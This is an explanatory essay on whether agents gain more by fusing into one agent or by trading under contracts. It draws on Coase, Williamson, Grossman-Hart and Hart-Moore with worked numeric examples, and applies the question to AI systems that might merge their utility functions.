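# When agents gain from fusing into one rather than trading by contract

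## Trading, contracting and fusing: the basic ideas

Two agents with different goals can often achieve more together than apart. They can stay separate and trade under a contract, or they can fuse into a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. Which option is better depends on the difficulties and losses each involves. Economists have studied a version of this choice since 1937, when Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if people can buy what they need from one another on the market. In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai raised the question for AI systems and suggested that they might find merging more efficient than trading. If so, many separate systems could end up as a few, or as one.

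### Gains from cooperation

An agent here is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a state or a computer program. Its utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. The agent tries to maximize its expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. An agent that rates one outcome at 10 and another at 0 will therefore prefer a sure outcome worth 6 to an even chance of the two, which has an expected utility of 5. The numbers have no natural unit, since doubling all of them changes none of the agent's choices, and this makes it difficult to add two agents' utilities together.

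Agents can gain from cooperating when some joint plan gives each of them more utility than it would get alone. They need not share a goal. In an example from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Moral Trade*, Paul cares about global poverty and thinks animals do not matter morally, while Victoria cares far more about animals than about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty. Each thinks what the other does is well worth the sacrifice.

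Sometimes the alternative to cooperation is a fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two equally strong factions, one that wants to preserve wild ecosystems and one that wants to end the suffering of wild animals. Total victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0, so each expects 50 from a fight. A settlement that lets each side keep what matters most to it might be worth 60 to each, so both would prefer it. But an agent whose returns increase with scale would rather fight for everything than split the resources evenly. If its utility grows with the square of its resources, for example, an even chance of getting everything is worth twice as much to it as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

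### Contract and fusion

A contract is an agreement about what each party will do and under what conditions. Enforcement is whatever makes a party keep the contract when it would gain by breaking it, such as a court, a deposit held by a third party, or the prospect of losing future business. A contract is complete if it covers every situation that could arise, and incomplete if it leaves some situations open or depends on facts that no enforcer can check.

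Fusion means that two or more agents hand their resources to a single new or modified agent that pursues an agreed compromise between their goals. People also call this "merging", but that word can mean at least three things: common ownership, where one holder has title to all the assets; common control, where one decision-maker directs how everyone uses them; and common values, where whoever acts for the merged body wants the same outcome. Each can easily exist without the others. Two siblings may own a house jointly but run separate floors of it. Allied armies may serve under one general while each government keeps its own troops and war aims. Two volunteers at a food bank may want the same thing without sharing property or a boss.

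When two companies merge, they get common ownership and control but not common values, because the managers and staff still have careers, friends and pet projects of their own. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs. From here on, fusion requires merging ownership, control and values all at once, which human organisations have managed only in small approximations.

The usual way to write down the compromise is a weighted sum of the two utility functions:

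U = w·U1 + (1−w)·U2, with w between 0 and 1.

The weight w sets how much each party's goals count. It also has to convert one agent's units of utility into the other's, and there is no predetermined exchange rate. Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that each extra dollar adds the same fixed amount of utility for both parties. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) considers a case without money, in which two agents, Caesar and Bibulus, have utilities that run from 0 to 1. Raising Caesar's utility from 0.8 to 1 lowers Bibulus's by about 0.4. Although the two scales cover the same range, a point on one is not equal to a point on the other. Choosing w is therefore partly a bargain over how much influence each agent has.

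### A worked example

Suppose Agent 1 cares only about the number of trees planted and Agent 2 only about the number of wells dug. Each owns a machine that can run for ten days, but each machine is better suited to the other agent's goal. In a day, Agent 1's machine can plant 1 tree or dig 3 wells, and Agent 2's can plant 3 trees or dig 1 well.

| Use of the machines | Trees (U1) | Wells (U2) | Weighted sum at w = 0.5 | Weighted sum at w = 0.8 |
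|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent works alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Each machine serves the other agent's goal | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both machines plant trees | 40 | 0 | 20 | 32 |
| Both machines dig wells | 0 | 40 | 20 | 8 |

A contract under which each agent runs its machine for the other's benefit raises both from 10 to 30. Without enforcement, however, each agent gets more by cheating, whatever the other does. If Agent 1 digs wells as promised and Agent 2 digs wells too, Agent 2 ends up with 40 wells and Agent 1 with no trees. In a single encounter, two agents who care only about their own totals will therefore both cheat and end up back at 10.

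If the two agents fuse instead, the new agent owns both machines and maximises the weighted sum. Each day, the first machine adds w to the sum if it plants a tree and 3(1−w) if it digs wells, so the fused agent uses it to dig whenever w is below 3/4. By the same calculation, it uses the second machine to plant trees whenever w is above 1/4. Any weight between those limits produces 30 trees and 30 wells, the same as the contract. A weight of 0.8 would produce 40 trees and no wells, so Agent 2, who can dig 10 wells alone, would refuse to fuse on those terms.

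A tougher Agent 1 might hold out for a contract that yields 36 trees and 12 wells, with its own machine planting trees on six of the ten days. At w = 3/4, the fused agent rates this outcome at 30, the same as the even exchange and the same as 40 trees with no wells. The founders would have to add an instruction for breaking the tie, since the weight alone doesn't.

### Coase and the zero-cost benchmark

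Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, worked through a similar comparison with a farmer and a cattle-raiser on neighbouring land. Crops sell at $1 a ton. Two straying steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser is legally liable, he must pay $3 in compensation to keep that steer. Otherwise, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to remove it, and he forgoes that payment by keeping it. Either way, the steer stays only if it earns more than $3 above its other costs. The legal rule affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd. A single owner of both farms would make the same calculation, adding the two incomes with equal weight.

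Coase concluded that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties will always rearrange their rights if doing so raises the value of production. George Stigler later named this the Coase theorem, and economists have argued about its wording ever since. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) separates two claims within it. The efficiency claim is that rational agents will exhaust the gains from trade if transacting is free. The invariance claim is that they will reach the same allocation whoever held the rights at the start, and it needs further conditions that stop a party's wealth from affecting what it wants or can pay for. The example of the tree-planter and the well-digger satisfies only the first claim. If Agent 1 had owned both machines from the beginning, it would have planted 40 trees, and Agent 2 would have had nothing to offer in exchange. That outcome is also efficient, but it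 corresponds to a much higher w, because the weights depend in part on the agents' starting positions.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal, the standard economic sense of efficient, if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider an agent that acts for two parties and can choose between plans at random. They show that every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. The proof treats each plan as a point whose coordinates are the two expected utilities. Because the agent can randomise, the points fill a convex shape, and each point on its outer edge is the farthest one in some direction, which is given by the weights.

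The same connection came up in a 2019 forum discussion of Dai's post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which suggested that AIs could merge by combining their utility functions. One reader replied that maximising such a compromise utility function is the same thing as efficiency in Coase's sense, and that when agents fall short of it, some obstacle is responsible, which one could in principle write down as a transaction cost. This is correct as a statement about outcomes. Two agents under a perfect contract behave as though they were maximising a weighted sum of their utility functions, even though neither wants to maximise that sum.

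Differences in belief complicate the match. Critch and Russell describe a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Both would like a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, since each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that looks at the cake first and then applies fixed weights cannot carry out that bet. With equal weights, it would cut the cake in half, for 20 each. To do as well as the bet, the robot must shift weight over time toward the party whose predictions turn out better. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* likens such weights to money, since agents can compensate one another with influence over the joint agent. Dai had run into a version of the problem within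 two months of the first proposal, and in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) gave cases in which two rational agents would refuse a plain weighted sum.

With suitable weights, fusion can equal a perfect contract but cannot beat one. It can be the better choice only where contracts use up resources, are incomplete or cannot be enforced. In the machine example, suppose that writing and policing the contract takes k of each machine's ten days. The exchange then leaves each agent with 3(10−k) instead of 30. If an enforcer can check only the first six days, the agents will swap six days and spend the other four on their own goals, ending with 22 each. With no enforcement, they get 10 each. A fused agent that takes f days to set up and run delivers 3(10−f) to each party, so it does better than the contract that takes k days when f is smaller than k. If both f and k exceed six and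 two-thirds days, the agents do best to work separately on their own goals.

Medema regards the Coase theorem as a benchmark of this sort, useful for finding what goes wrong in practice, and doubts that any real policy problem meets its conditions. Zero transaction costs would require fully specified property rights and free information, so that everyone knew everything relevant about everyone else. Laboratory experiments can come close to these conditions. In Hoffman and Spitzer's experiments in the 1980s, about 95% of bargains were efficient when the participants knew one another's payoffs, even in groups of more than three dozen. In a later experiment, 38 of 40 trials ended efficiently even though one party risked having to hold a foul-tasting liquid in the mouth. Results were mixed when participants had private information, and efficiency tended to suffer when contracts were imperfectly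 enforceable. People seem able to bargain well enough, at least for small stakes, but outside the laboratory they have no experimenter to give them the facts and enforce the deal.

### The costs on each side

Coase recognized that real markets have frictions, and his 1960 article lists what a transaction involves: finding someone to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up the contract, and checking that the other side complies. Dai's message adds the deals that never happen because one party knows something the other does not. Agreements that run for years also bring the cost of renegotiating when circumstances or bargaining positions change. These transaction costs depend on technology. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost, though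 it also expects new frictions such as congestion.

Coase presented the firm as one way to avoid such costs. The firm in effect acquires the legal rights of all the parties and replaces the bargains between them with administrative decisions. This is attractive when the parties need a long-term agreement about something hard to put into words, such as how much noise or smell a neighbour may make. But administration has its own costs, which Coase expected to be high when one organisation runs many diverse activities. Human firms also bear agency costs, because their members keep their own interests.

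Full fusion would remove that last item if the new agent had the agreed values, but it adds others. The parties must still bargain, now over the weights. They must express their goals in a form that a successor can pursue, build the successor, and verify before the handover that it will maximise the sum they agreed on. They must also accept that the handover may be final, because an agent that has given up all its resources has nothing left to bargain with if the weights turn out to be wrong or the successor's goals drift.

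## 1937 to 1985: Why firms exist and what limits their size

In the economics textbooks of the 1930s, prices drew resources to wherever they were worth most, without anyone directing them. Inside a company, however, a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to. The economist D. H. Robertson had described firms as "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation". Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, set out to fill this gap in the theory by explaining why firms exist and why they do not grow until they replace the market entirely.

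### The cost of using prices

Coase argued that firms exist because they avoid some of the transaction costs of using the market, the most obvious of which is finding out what the relevant prices are. A single long contract would also save on repeated negotiation, but the longer it runs, the less the buyer knows about what he will need. A worker may not much mind which of several tasks he does on a given day next year, but his employer will care a great deal and cannot yet say which one he will need.

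An employment contract avoids this by leaving out the details. The worker agrees to obey the employer within limits in return for a wage, and the contract states only those limits. It replaces the separate contracts he would otherwise need with everyone he works alongside. In a footnote, Coase called a contract that set no limits on the employer's power voluntary slavery, and cited a legal authority who thought it void. Fusion is close to that unlimited contract, except that the new agent also takes on the goals of the party that joins it.

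Coase also considered other explanations for why firms exist. Some people might enjoy working under a boss, but he saw more people giving up income to be independent. A sales tax applies to market transactions but not to transfers within a firm, so it makes firms larger, though Coase doubted that such taxes had created firms. The economist Frank Knight had argued that uncertainty creates firms, because confident people guarantee the timid a fixed wage and in return direct their work. Coase replied that contractors often work for a guaranteed sum without taking orders, and that people with good judgement can sell advice instead of directing other people's work.

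### Where a firm stops growing

Coase thought three things prevent one big firm from carrying on all production, even though organising work inside a firm avoids market costs. Each additional transaction becomes more expensive to organise as the firm grows, the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to use each resource, and some people want higher pay to work in a large firm than in a small one. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market or organising it in another firm.

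Suppose a furniture maker needs six services, such as haulage and varnishing. Dealing with an outside supplier costs $10 a week for each service, on top of the price. Managing a service in-house avoids that cost, but each one added takes up more of the owner's time.

| Services in-house | Weekly cost of organising the latest one | Total organising cost | Remaining market cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
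| 0 | – | $0 | $60 | $60 |
| 1 | $4 | $4 | $50 | $54 |
| 2 | $6 | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| 3 | $8 | $18 | $30 | $48 |
| 4 | $10 | $28 | $20 | $48 |
| 5 | $13 | $41 | $10 | $51 |
| 6 | $17 | $58 | $0 | $58 |

The fourth service costs $10 either way, so the firm has no reason to go further. Doing everything in-house is slightly cheaper than buying everything from outside, but both cost much more than a mixture. Two agents who compare complete fusion with contracting for everything may likewise overlook a cheaper arrangement in between.

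New technology can move the stopping point in either direction. Coase gave the example of the telephone, which makes it easier both to manage a distant workshop and to deal with a distant supplier. If the telephone cuts the market cost to $7 and leaves the organising costs unchanged, the furniture maker will keep only two services in-house. If it halves every organising cost and cuts the market cost by only $1, the furniture maker will bring all six in-house.

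For decades, economists could not use Coase's rule because it gave them no way to tell in advance which transactions are expensive on the market. Without that, anyone can explain any firm after the fact by saying that its transaction costs must have been high.

### Williamson's refinement

Oliver Williamson tried to draw predictions from the theory. He mainly studied vertical integration, in which one firm owns successive stages of production, such as making car bodies and assembling cars. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) starts from two assumptions about people. Bounded rationality means that they try to act sensibly but cannot foresee or work out everything, so any complex contract they write will be incomplete. Opportunism, which he defines as "self-interest seeking with guile", means that some of them will mislead others, conceal information or break their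 word when they benefit from it.

The theory needs both assumptions, because people with unlimited foresight could settle every contingency in advance, and people who never cheated could sign a contract with little more than a general clause. In it they would promise to disclose everything relevant, always maximise their joint profit, and divide the gains in a fixed ratio. Williamson saw no reason for either group to replace market exchange. His general clause closely resembles the agreement behind a fused agent, but he thought it useless among humans because nobody could enforce it. He remarked in passing that robots obey without social conditioning, though only within a limited range of responses.

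Transactions differ in three ways that matter for the choice between merging and contracting. The most important is asset specificity, Williamson's term for how much a deal depends on relationship-specific investment. A delivery lorry can serve any customer, but a die that stamps the door of one car model has only scrap value without that model. The investment may also be a plant built next door to a customer, a skill useful to only one employer, or capacity added for a single buyer. Many suppliers may bid for the original contract, but once the winner has made such an investment, neither side can replace the other cheaply. Either can then attempt a hold-up, using the partner's sunk investment to force better terms. Economists did not model this formally until the 1980s.

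Uncertainty matters because it forces the parties to change their plans. This is harmless where investments are general, since a dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere. But partners who are stuck with each other must renegotiate after every change. Both want the adjustment, but each also wants as much of the gain as possible, so they either haggle at length or keep quiet about improvements to avoid the argument. Frequency, the third property, determines whether it is worth setting up a special organisation to deal with the problem.

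Suppose each change of plan costs two separate firms $30 in haggling, and a merger would end the haggling but add $450 a year in administration. The firms should stay separate if they make ten changes a year, which cost $300 in haggling, but merge if they make twenty, which cost $600. A merger ends the haggling because a common boss can settle each change by giving an order. Courts will hear a dispute between two companies but generally leave a company to settle disputes between its own divisions, so Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, calls the firm its own court of final appeal.

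### What a merger does not cure

After an order settles a dispute, the people involved still want what they wanted before. Michael Jensen and William Meckling worked out one consequence in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). A sole owner who spends $1,000 of the company's money on a grander office bears the whole cost. If he sells 40% of the shares and stays on as manager, he bears only $600 of it, so he will spend more freely. Outside investors expect this and pay less for the shares. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what the owners spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, and the loss that remains after both.

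Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz had found a related problem among workers in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, nobody can tell from the result how hard each tried. In a team of ten that shares its earnings equally, a member whose slacking costs the team $100 loses only $10. Alchian and Demsetz proposed a monitor who watches the others, pays them, and keeps what is left, which gives him a reason to watch carefully. They took this arrangement to be the essence of the firm, though Williamson reports that Alchian later came to think that asset specificity is the basis of firms.

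Williamson added the costs of bureaucracy. Managers overestimate how much complexity they can handle. They forgive failures in a department that would make them drop an outside supplier, and they trade favours with one another. They may keep an unprofitable workshop running by approving each replacement machine separately, without asking whether the workshop should exist. Williamson admitted that economists knew far less about the failures of bureaucracies than about the failures of markets.

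The capacity of its managers also limits a firm's size. Knight thought that uncertainty eventually overwhelms any single manager. In the 1960s, Williamson had blamed the loss of information between layers of management. He drew on experiments by the psychologist F. C. Bartlett, who had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from a sketch of an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Since a manager can deal directly with only a few subordinates, a bigger firm needs more layers, and the information that reaches its head office is more distorted.

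### The puzzle of selective intervention

Williamson later decided that his own explanation was inadequate, because a large firm need not run everything from the top. It could buy a supplier, let it operate as before, and step in only when doing so brings a net gain, a policy Williamson called selective intervention. The merged firm would then never do worse than the two separate ones and would sometimes do better. By the same argument, firms could keep merging until the whole economy was one firm. Williamson therefore had to explain why firms cannot carry out selective intervention.

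His explanation is a commitment problem. When the supplier's owner sells out and stays on to manage the unit, the deal depends on promises that neither side can make binding:

- Headquarters promises that the manager will go on receiving the unit's profits, but it now controls the accounts. Suppose the unit makes 1,000 parts for $8 each and "sells" them to another division at $10, so that the manager earns $2,000. Headquarters can charge the unit an extra $1.50 a part for overheads and leave him with $500. An independent supplier could take its machines elsewhere, but the manager no longer owns any.
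- The manager promises to look after the machines. Since he keeps the profits and headquarters owns the equipment, he gains by running it hard and postponing repairs. The damage comes to light late and is difficult to prove.
- Headquarters promises to step in only when the firm as a whole will gain. It also judges when that is, and it can misdescribe the situation to suit itself.
- Headquarters promises to report the gains from stepping in honestly and to share them as agreed, but the manager has no independent way to check the figures.

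Firms that foresee these problems usually pay the manager a salary. He then has less reason to abuse the machines or worry about the accounting, but also less reason to cut costs or invent anything. The merger can weaken incentives even if the supplier's managers were already on salaries, because promotion may have gone to whoever argued the supplier's case best and may now go to whoever gets on with the other divisions. A merged firm therefore cannot keep the incentives of the small firm it bought and simply add a little coordination.

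Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, questions whether the impossibility of selective intervention is as strict as the name implies. *More on Selective Intervention* discusses arrangements that make meddling harder, such as trade unions, concern for reputation, and a steep hierarchy that keeps top managers poorly informed. It also describes the hearing-aid maker Oticon, where interventions from above made a very flat, decentralised organisation hard to sustain. According to the game-theoretic work it describes, a headquarters that behaves well typically has to pass up some chances to create value. The promise not to meddle thus seems possible to keep, but only by giving up some value. That loss is enough to defeat the argument for one giant firm, which assumed that headquarters could leave the units alone without losing anything.

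In *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, Peter Klein (2010) prefers to explain the limit on firm size by the loss of market prices rather than by broken promises. He follows the economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued that planners need market prices to work out what resources are worth. A firm that had absorbed all its suppliers and competitors would have no such prices to use.

### Evidence on vertical integration

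Williamson's theory predicts that firms will buy standard goods on the market and bring a transaction inside when it depends on relationship-specific investment and plans often change. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost economics by 2006 and cited reviews that found them broadly supportive. However, the tests mostly concern which transactions firms bring inside, and such correlations do not show that haggling or hold-up was the reason. Williamson had warned in 1985 that vertical integration often has several causes at once.

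Vertical integration has sometimes fallen as technology advanced. Richard Langlois, an economist who studies the history of firms, notes that Intel and Microsoft were far less vertically integrated than the industrial giants before them, and that IBM adapted to new conditions by giving up much of its integration.

The theory's most famous example turned out to be one of its weakest. In 1919, Fisher Body, the largest maker of car bodies in the United States, agreed to supply General Motors for ten years at cost plus 17.6%. In 1978, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Alchian described what followed as a hold-up. In the version that became standard, demand for closed cars rose sharply and Fisher exploited the formula by using too much labour and too little machinery, and by building its plants far from General Motors' assembly lines so it could charge for transport. Every wasted dollar added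 17.6 cents to its profit. General Motors found this intolerable and bought the company in 1926.

Coase had considered the underlying idea as an undergraduate. In March 1932, during a year of visiting American factories, he wrote to a friend that a supplier with specialised equipment risked its only customer leaving or forcing down the price. Businessmen told him that contracts could deal with this, for instance by having the customer buy the equipment. He also visited A. O. Smith in Milwaukee, which made car frames on highly automated machinery and shipped them hundreds of miles to Michigan. Much of the machinery was useful only for General Motors, yet the two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging.

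Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, went back to the records and rejected the standard story that Fisher had held up General Motors. General Motors had already bought 60% of Fisher in 1919, so it acquired only the remaining 40% in 1926. The body plants that Fisher built between 1922 and 1925, in places such as Flint, Lansing and St. Louis, stood near General Motors plants. The contract also forbade Fisher to charge General Motors more than it charged others for similar work. By 1924, three of the Fisher brothers sat on General Motors' board and executive committee, which would have been unlikely if Fisher had been cheating the company.

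Other historical work published alongside his also rejected the standard story. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found trust between the companies rather than opportunism. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, argued that General Motors wanted the brothers' skills and feared they would leave.

*Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (Peter Klein, 2007) quotes a paper in which Benjamin Klein still maintains that Fisher held up General Motors in 1922. In *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009), Benjamin Klein accepts that the new plants of 1922 to 1924 were next to General Motors' own, but argues that Fisher used its reluctance to build them as a threat in negotiations. Coase had interpreted the same reluctance as a dispute over who should pay for the buildings. General Motors did pay for at least one of them, and Coase thought it normal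 for a customer to finance equipment that served only that customer. Benjamin Klein's concession removes the claim about distant plants, which made the story memorable. The remaining disagreement is about how hard Fisher bargained, and the case can no longer serve as proof that hold-up drives firms to merge.

The case still illustrates how separate interests can divide partners who trust each other. In late 1925, General Motors wanted Fisher to close its Detroit plant and build in Flint, beside a General Motors assembly plant. The Fisher brothers preferred to expand in Detroit, probably in part because they had other customers to supply from there. The merger ended the dispute. The Flint plant opened in November 1926, and the Detroit plant closed the next year. But common ownership left General Motors dependent on the six brothers, who could still leave. In 1934, they threatened to do so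 together, which a member of the du Pont family, then a major investor in General Motors, called "almost a hold up", according to *The holdup game* (2020).

### Which limits come from separate interests

Most of the obstacles to growth in this literature exist because people keep their own goals after a merger. A manager who takes a grand office, a worker who slacks off on the loading dock and a headquarters that adjusts the accounts all gain at the organisation's expense. If everyone in the merged firm had no goals but the firm's, none of them would have a reason to act this way. The promises behind selective intervention would need no enforcement, since headquarters would gain nothing by breaking them. It would then be much harder to reject the argument that one firm could do everything a collection of small firms can do, and more.

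Some limits would remain because they do not depend on anyone's motives. A decision-maker can attend to only so many things at once. Messages lose detail on the way up even when nobody means to deceive, as when the owl became a cat. Much useful knowledge also belongs to a particular time and place, as the economist Friedrich Hayek stressed, and a distant headquarters may not learn of a broken machine or an impatient customer in time to act. Mises's problem of valuing resources without market prices would persist as well. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied organisations whose members have identical preferences but different information. The members still have to work out who should observe what, who should tell whom, and who should decide. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that AI agents might escape many of the limits on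 human firms, including slow communication. Even so, a fused agent with perfectly loyal parts would still have to solve Marschak and Radner's problem.

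## 1986 to 1999: Contracts with gaps, hold-up and ownership

Coase and Williamson explained why trade can be costly, but they said less about what a merger changes. A supplier's owner who sells out and stays on as manager is as self-interested as before, and if he would have cheated his customer, he might equally cheat his employer. Grossman and Hart (1986) raised this objection in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* and answered it with a formal model. They argued that a merger changes who decides whatever the contract leaves out. This affects how the parties divide their gains later, and so how much each is willing to invest now.

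### The hold-up problem

Suppose a seller makes a single unit of a component that one buyer values at 10. The seller can spend 8 to adapt the unit to the buyer's equipment, which raises its value to that buyer to 22. Adapting adds 12 at a cost of 8, for a net gain of 4. The unit costs nothing else to make, and nobody else wants it. The two sides agree on a price only after the seller has decided whether to adapt, and they split the value evenly.

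| | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller does not adapt | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Seller adapts | 11 | 11 − 8 = 3 | 11 | 14 |

The seller therefore leaves the unit as it is, and the gain of 4 is lost. If the seller did adapt it, the 8 would already be spent by the time they bargained, so the buyer would have no reason to share that cost. Both would be better off if the buyer promised 15 for an adapted unit and kept the promise, since each would then earn 7. But once the seller has adapted the unit, the buyer does better by breaking the promise and offering 11. Researchers tested this commitment problem on AI agents in 2026.

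A fused agent that gives equal weight to a dollar on either side compares 22 − 8 = 14 with 10, and adapts. It doesn't need a price, because it would be paying itself. However, the two agents must fuse before they invest. If the seller adapts first and they bargain over the weights afterwards, the buyer can hold up the seller over the weights just as it could over the price.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant that builds next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term coal contract, but they cannot list every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't rule it out. The mine can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive for the plant. A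 plant that foresees this may instead build midway between several mines and pay more for transport.

Williamson was mostly concerned with the haggling that follows a change of plan. In Grossman and Hart's model, this haggling wastes nothing and always leads to the best agreement still open to the parties. The only loss comes from investments that one of them made badly or not at all.

### Residual control rights

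Grossman and Hart distinguish the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual control rights, which cover everything else. Owning an asset means holding the residual control rights over it. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book, and the book sells unexpectedly well. If the contract doesn't mention a second print run, whoever owns the press decides whether to do one. A printer who owns the press can refuse until the publisher offers a high enough price.

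In this theory, a firm is a set of assets under one owner. Some insurance agents own their client lists, while others work from a list the company owns. If the company owns the list and all the other important assets, Grossman and Hart regard it as equally integrated whether its agents are employees or contractors. They also assume that a customer learns nothing new by merging with its supplier, since a contract could let it audit an outside supplier as thoroughly as its own subsidiary.

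Ownership affects bargaining because it determines what each side can do if the talks fail. Let V be the joint value when the parties agree, and let D1 and D2 be what each would get without an agreement. If they split the gain from agreeing evenly, party 1 receives

D1 + ½(V − D1 − D2) = ½V + ½D1 − ½D2.

Part of the reward for investing therefore depends on D1, an outcome that never happens, because the parties always agree in the end.

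In the component example, D1 and D2 were both zero. Now suppose the seller owns the machine that makes the component and could sell the unit elsewhere for 14 if it is adapted and 4 if it isn't. If the seller adapts the unit, it receives half of 22 plus half of 14, which is 18, and keeps 10 after paying the 8 to adapt. If it doesn't adapt, it receives half of 10 plus half of 4, which is 7. The seller now adapts, even though it still sells to the original buyer.

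If the buyer owns the machine, the seller has nothing to sell elsewhere, and each side earns 5 as before. If the seller owns it, the buyer earns 22 − 18 = 4. Transferring the machine to the seller therefore lowers the buyer's earnings by 1 and raises the seller's by 5, so any price for it between 1 and 5 makes both better off.

But ownership can protect one side only by taking protection away from the other. Suppose the buyer can also spend 8 to retrain its staff, which adds another 12 to the joint value. If the buyer owned the machine, it could keep 10 of that 12 without the seller. An owner then gains 6 + 5 = 11 by investing 8, while a non-owner gains only 6.

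| Who owns the machine | Does the seller invest? | Does the buyer invest? | Joint value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller | Yes | No | 14 |
| The buyer | No | Yes | 14 |
| Both, each with a veto | No | No | 10 |
| A fused agent | Yes | Yes | 18 |

If retraining added 15 instead of 12, the buyer should own the machine, because the joint value would be 17 under the buyer's ownership and still 14 under the seller's. In general, the side whose investment matters more should own the asset. Grossman and Hart also describe two easy cases. The firms should stay separate if each cares mainly about how its own assets are used, and one firm should own both sets of assets if the other hardly cares how either is used.

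The coal mine shows the same trade-off. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order cleaner coal and safely build next door. But a mine manager who thinks of a better way to dig now needs the plant's permission, and the plant can demand part of the gain. Common ownership therefore moves the problem from the plant to the manager, who has less reason to look for improvements. The trade-off disappears only if the two sides have common values. A single agent with a single goal running both would build next door and look for improvements, since it wouldn't matter which side received the gain.

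An owner may even invest too much. Suppose an investment costs 8, adds 6 to the joint value and adds 12 to what the owner would get if the talks failed. The owner gains half of each amount, 3 + 6 = 9, and so invests, even though the investment costs 2 more than it adds to the joint value. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of firm scope*, point to later models in which taking assets away from someone improves that person's incentives, for instance by discouraging efforts to grab a larger share.

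The theory also offers a solution to Williamson's puzzle of selective intervention. An owner cannot promise by contract to use residual control rights only when doing so helps the whole firm, because these are the rights that nobody could spell out in advance.

### Many people, many vetoes

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended the theory to any number of people and assets. It treats ownership as the right to keep others from using an asset. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer who dislikes one worker at an outside firm can only drop the whole firm.

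Their main example is set on a luxury yacht. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to one passenger, a tycoon, and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree before he can profit from his new skill. An equal three-way split would give him 80, less than he would spend, so he doesn't learn it. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so the chef bargains with the tycoon alone and gets 120, which covers the 100. He would also get 120 if he owned the yacht himself.

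Now suppose the skipper can add another 240 for the tycoon by spending 100 to study the history of the local islands. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would face a three-way split and wouldn't invest. If the tycoon owns it, both the chef and the skipper invest. The tycoon is therefore the best owner, even though he invests nothing, because the others need his agreement in any case.

Hart and Moore also show that assets that are useless apart, such as the yacht's hull and its galley, should have a single owner, because a second owner only adds another person with a veto. Under an equal split, someone who needs the consent of nine others keeps a tenth of whatever his investment adds. Hold-up therefore gets worse as the number of necessary parties grows. This increases the potential gain from fusion, although ten parties would also find it harder than two to agree on the weights.

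Buying assets gives little protection against someone who can't be replaced. If nobody else could run the coal mine, its manager could demand a large pay rise before switching to cleaner coal, even as an employee. The Fisher brothers had similar power over General Motors. In *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, Holmström (1999) raised the more basic objection that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do.

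Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the theory to prisons in 1997. A government's contract with a private prison company can cover food, hygiene and health care in detail, but it leaves large gaps on the use of force and the quality of the guards. The company can use its residual control rights to save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards. If the government owns the prison, it can forbid this, but the warden then has less reason to develop better rehabilitation programmes. They concluded that the case for private maximum-security prisons is weak and cited some evidence of more violence in private prisons. A company that shared the government's goals would make the same trade-offs between cost and safety, so it would not matter who owned the prison.

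### When a contract is enough

A contract can sometimes solve the hold-up problem without a change of ownership. If a court could tell an adapted unit from an unadapted one, the parties could agree on a price of 15 for the first and nothing for the second, and the seller would adapt. Even when the court cannot observe the investment, a contract may work if the investment benefits the party who makes it.

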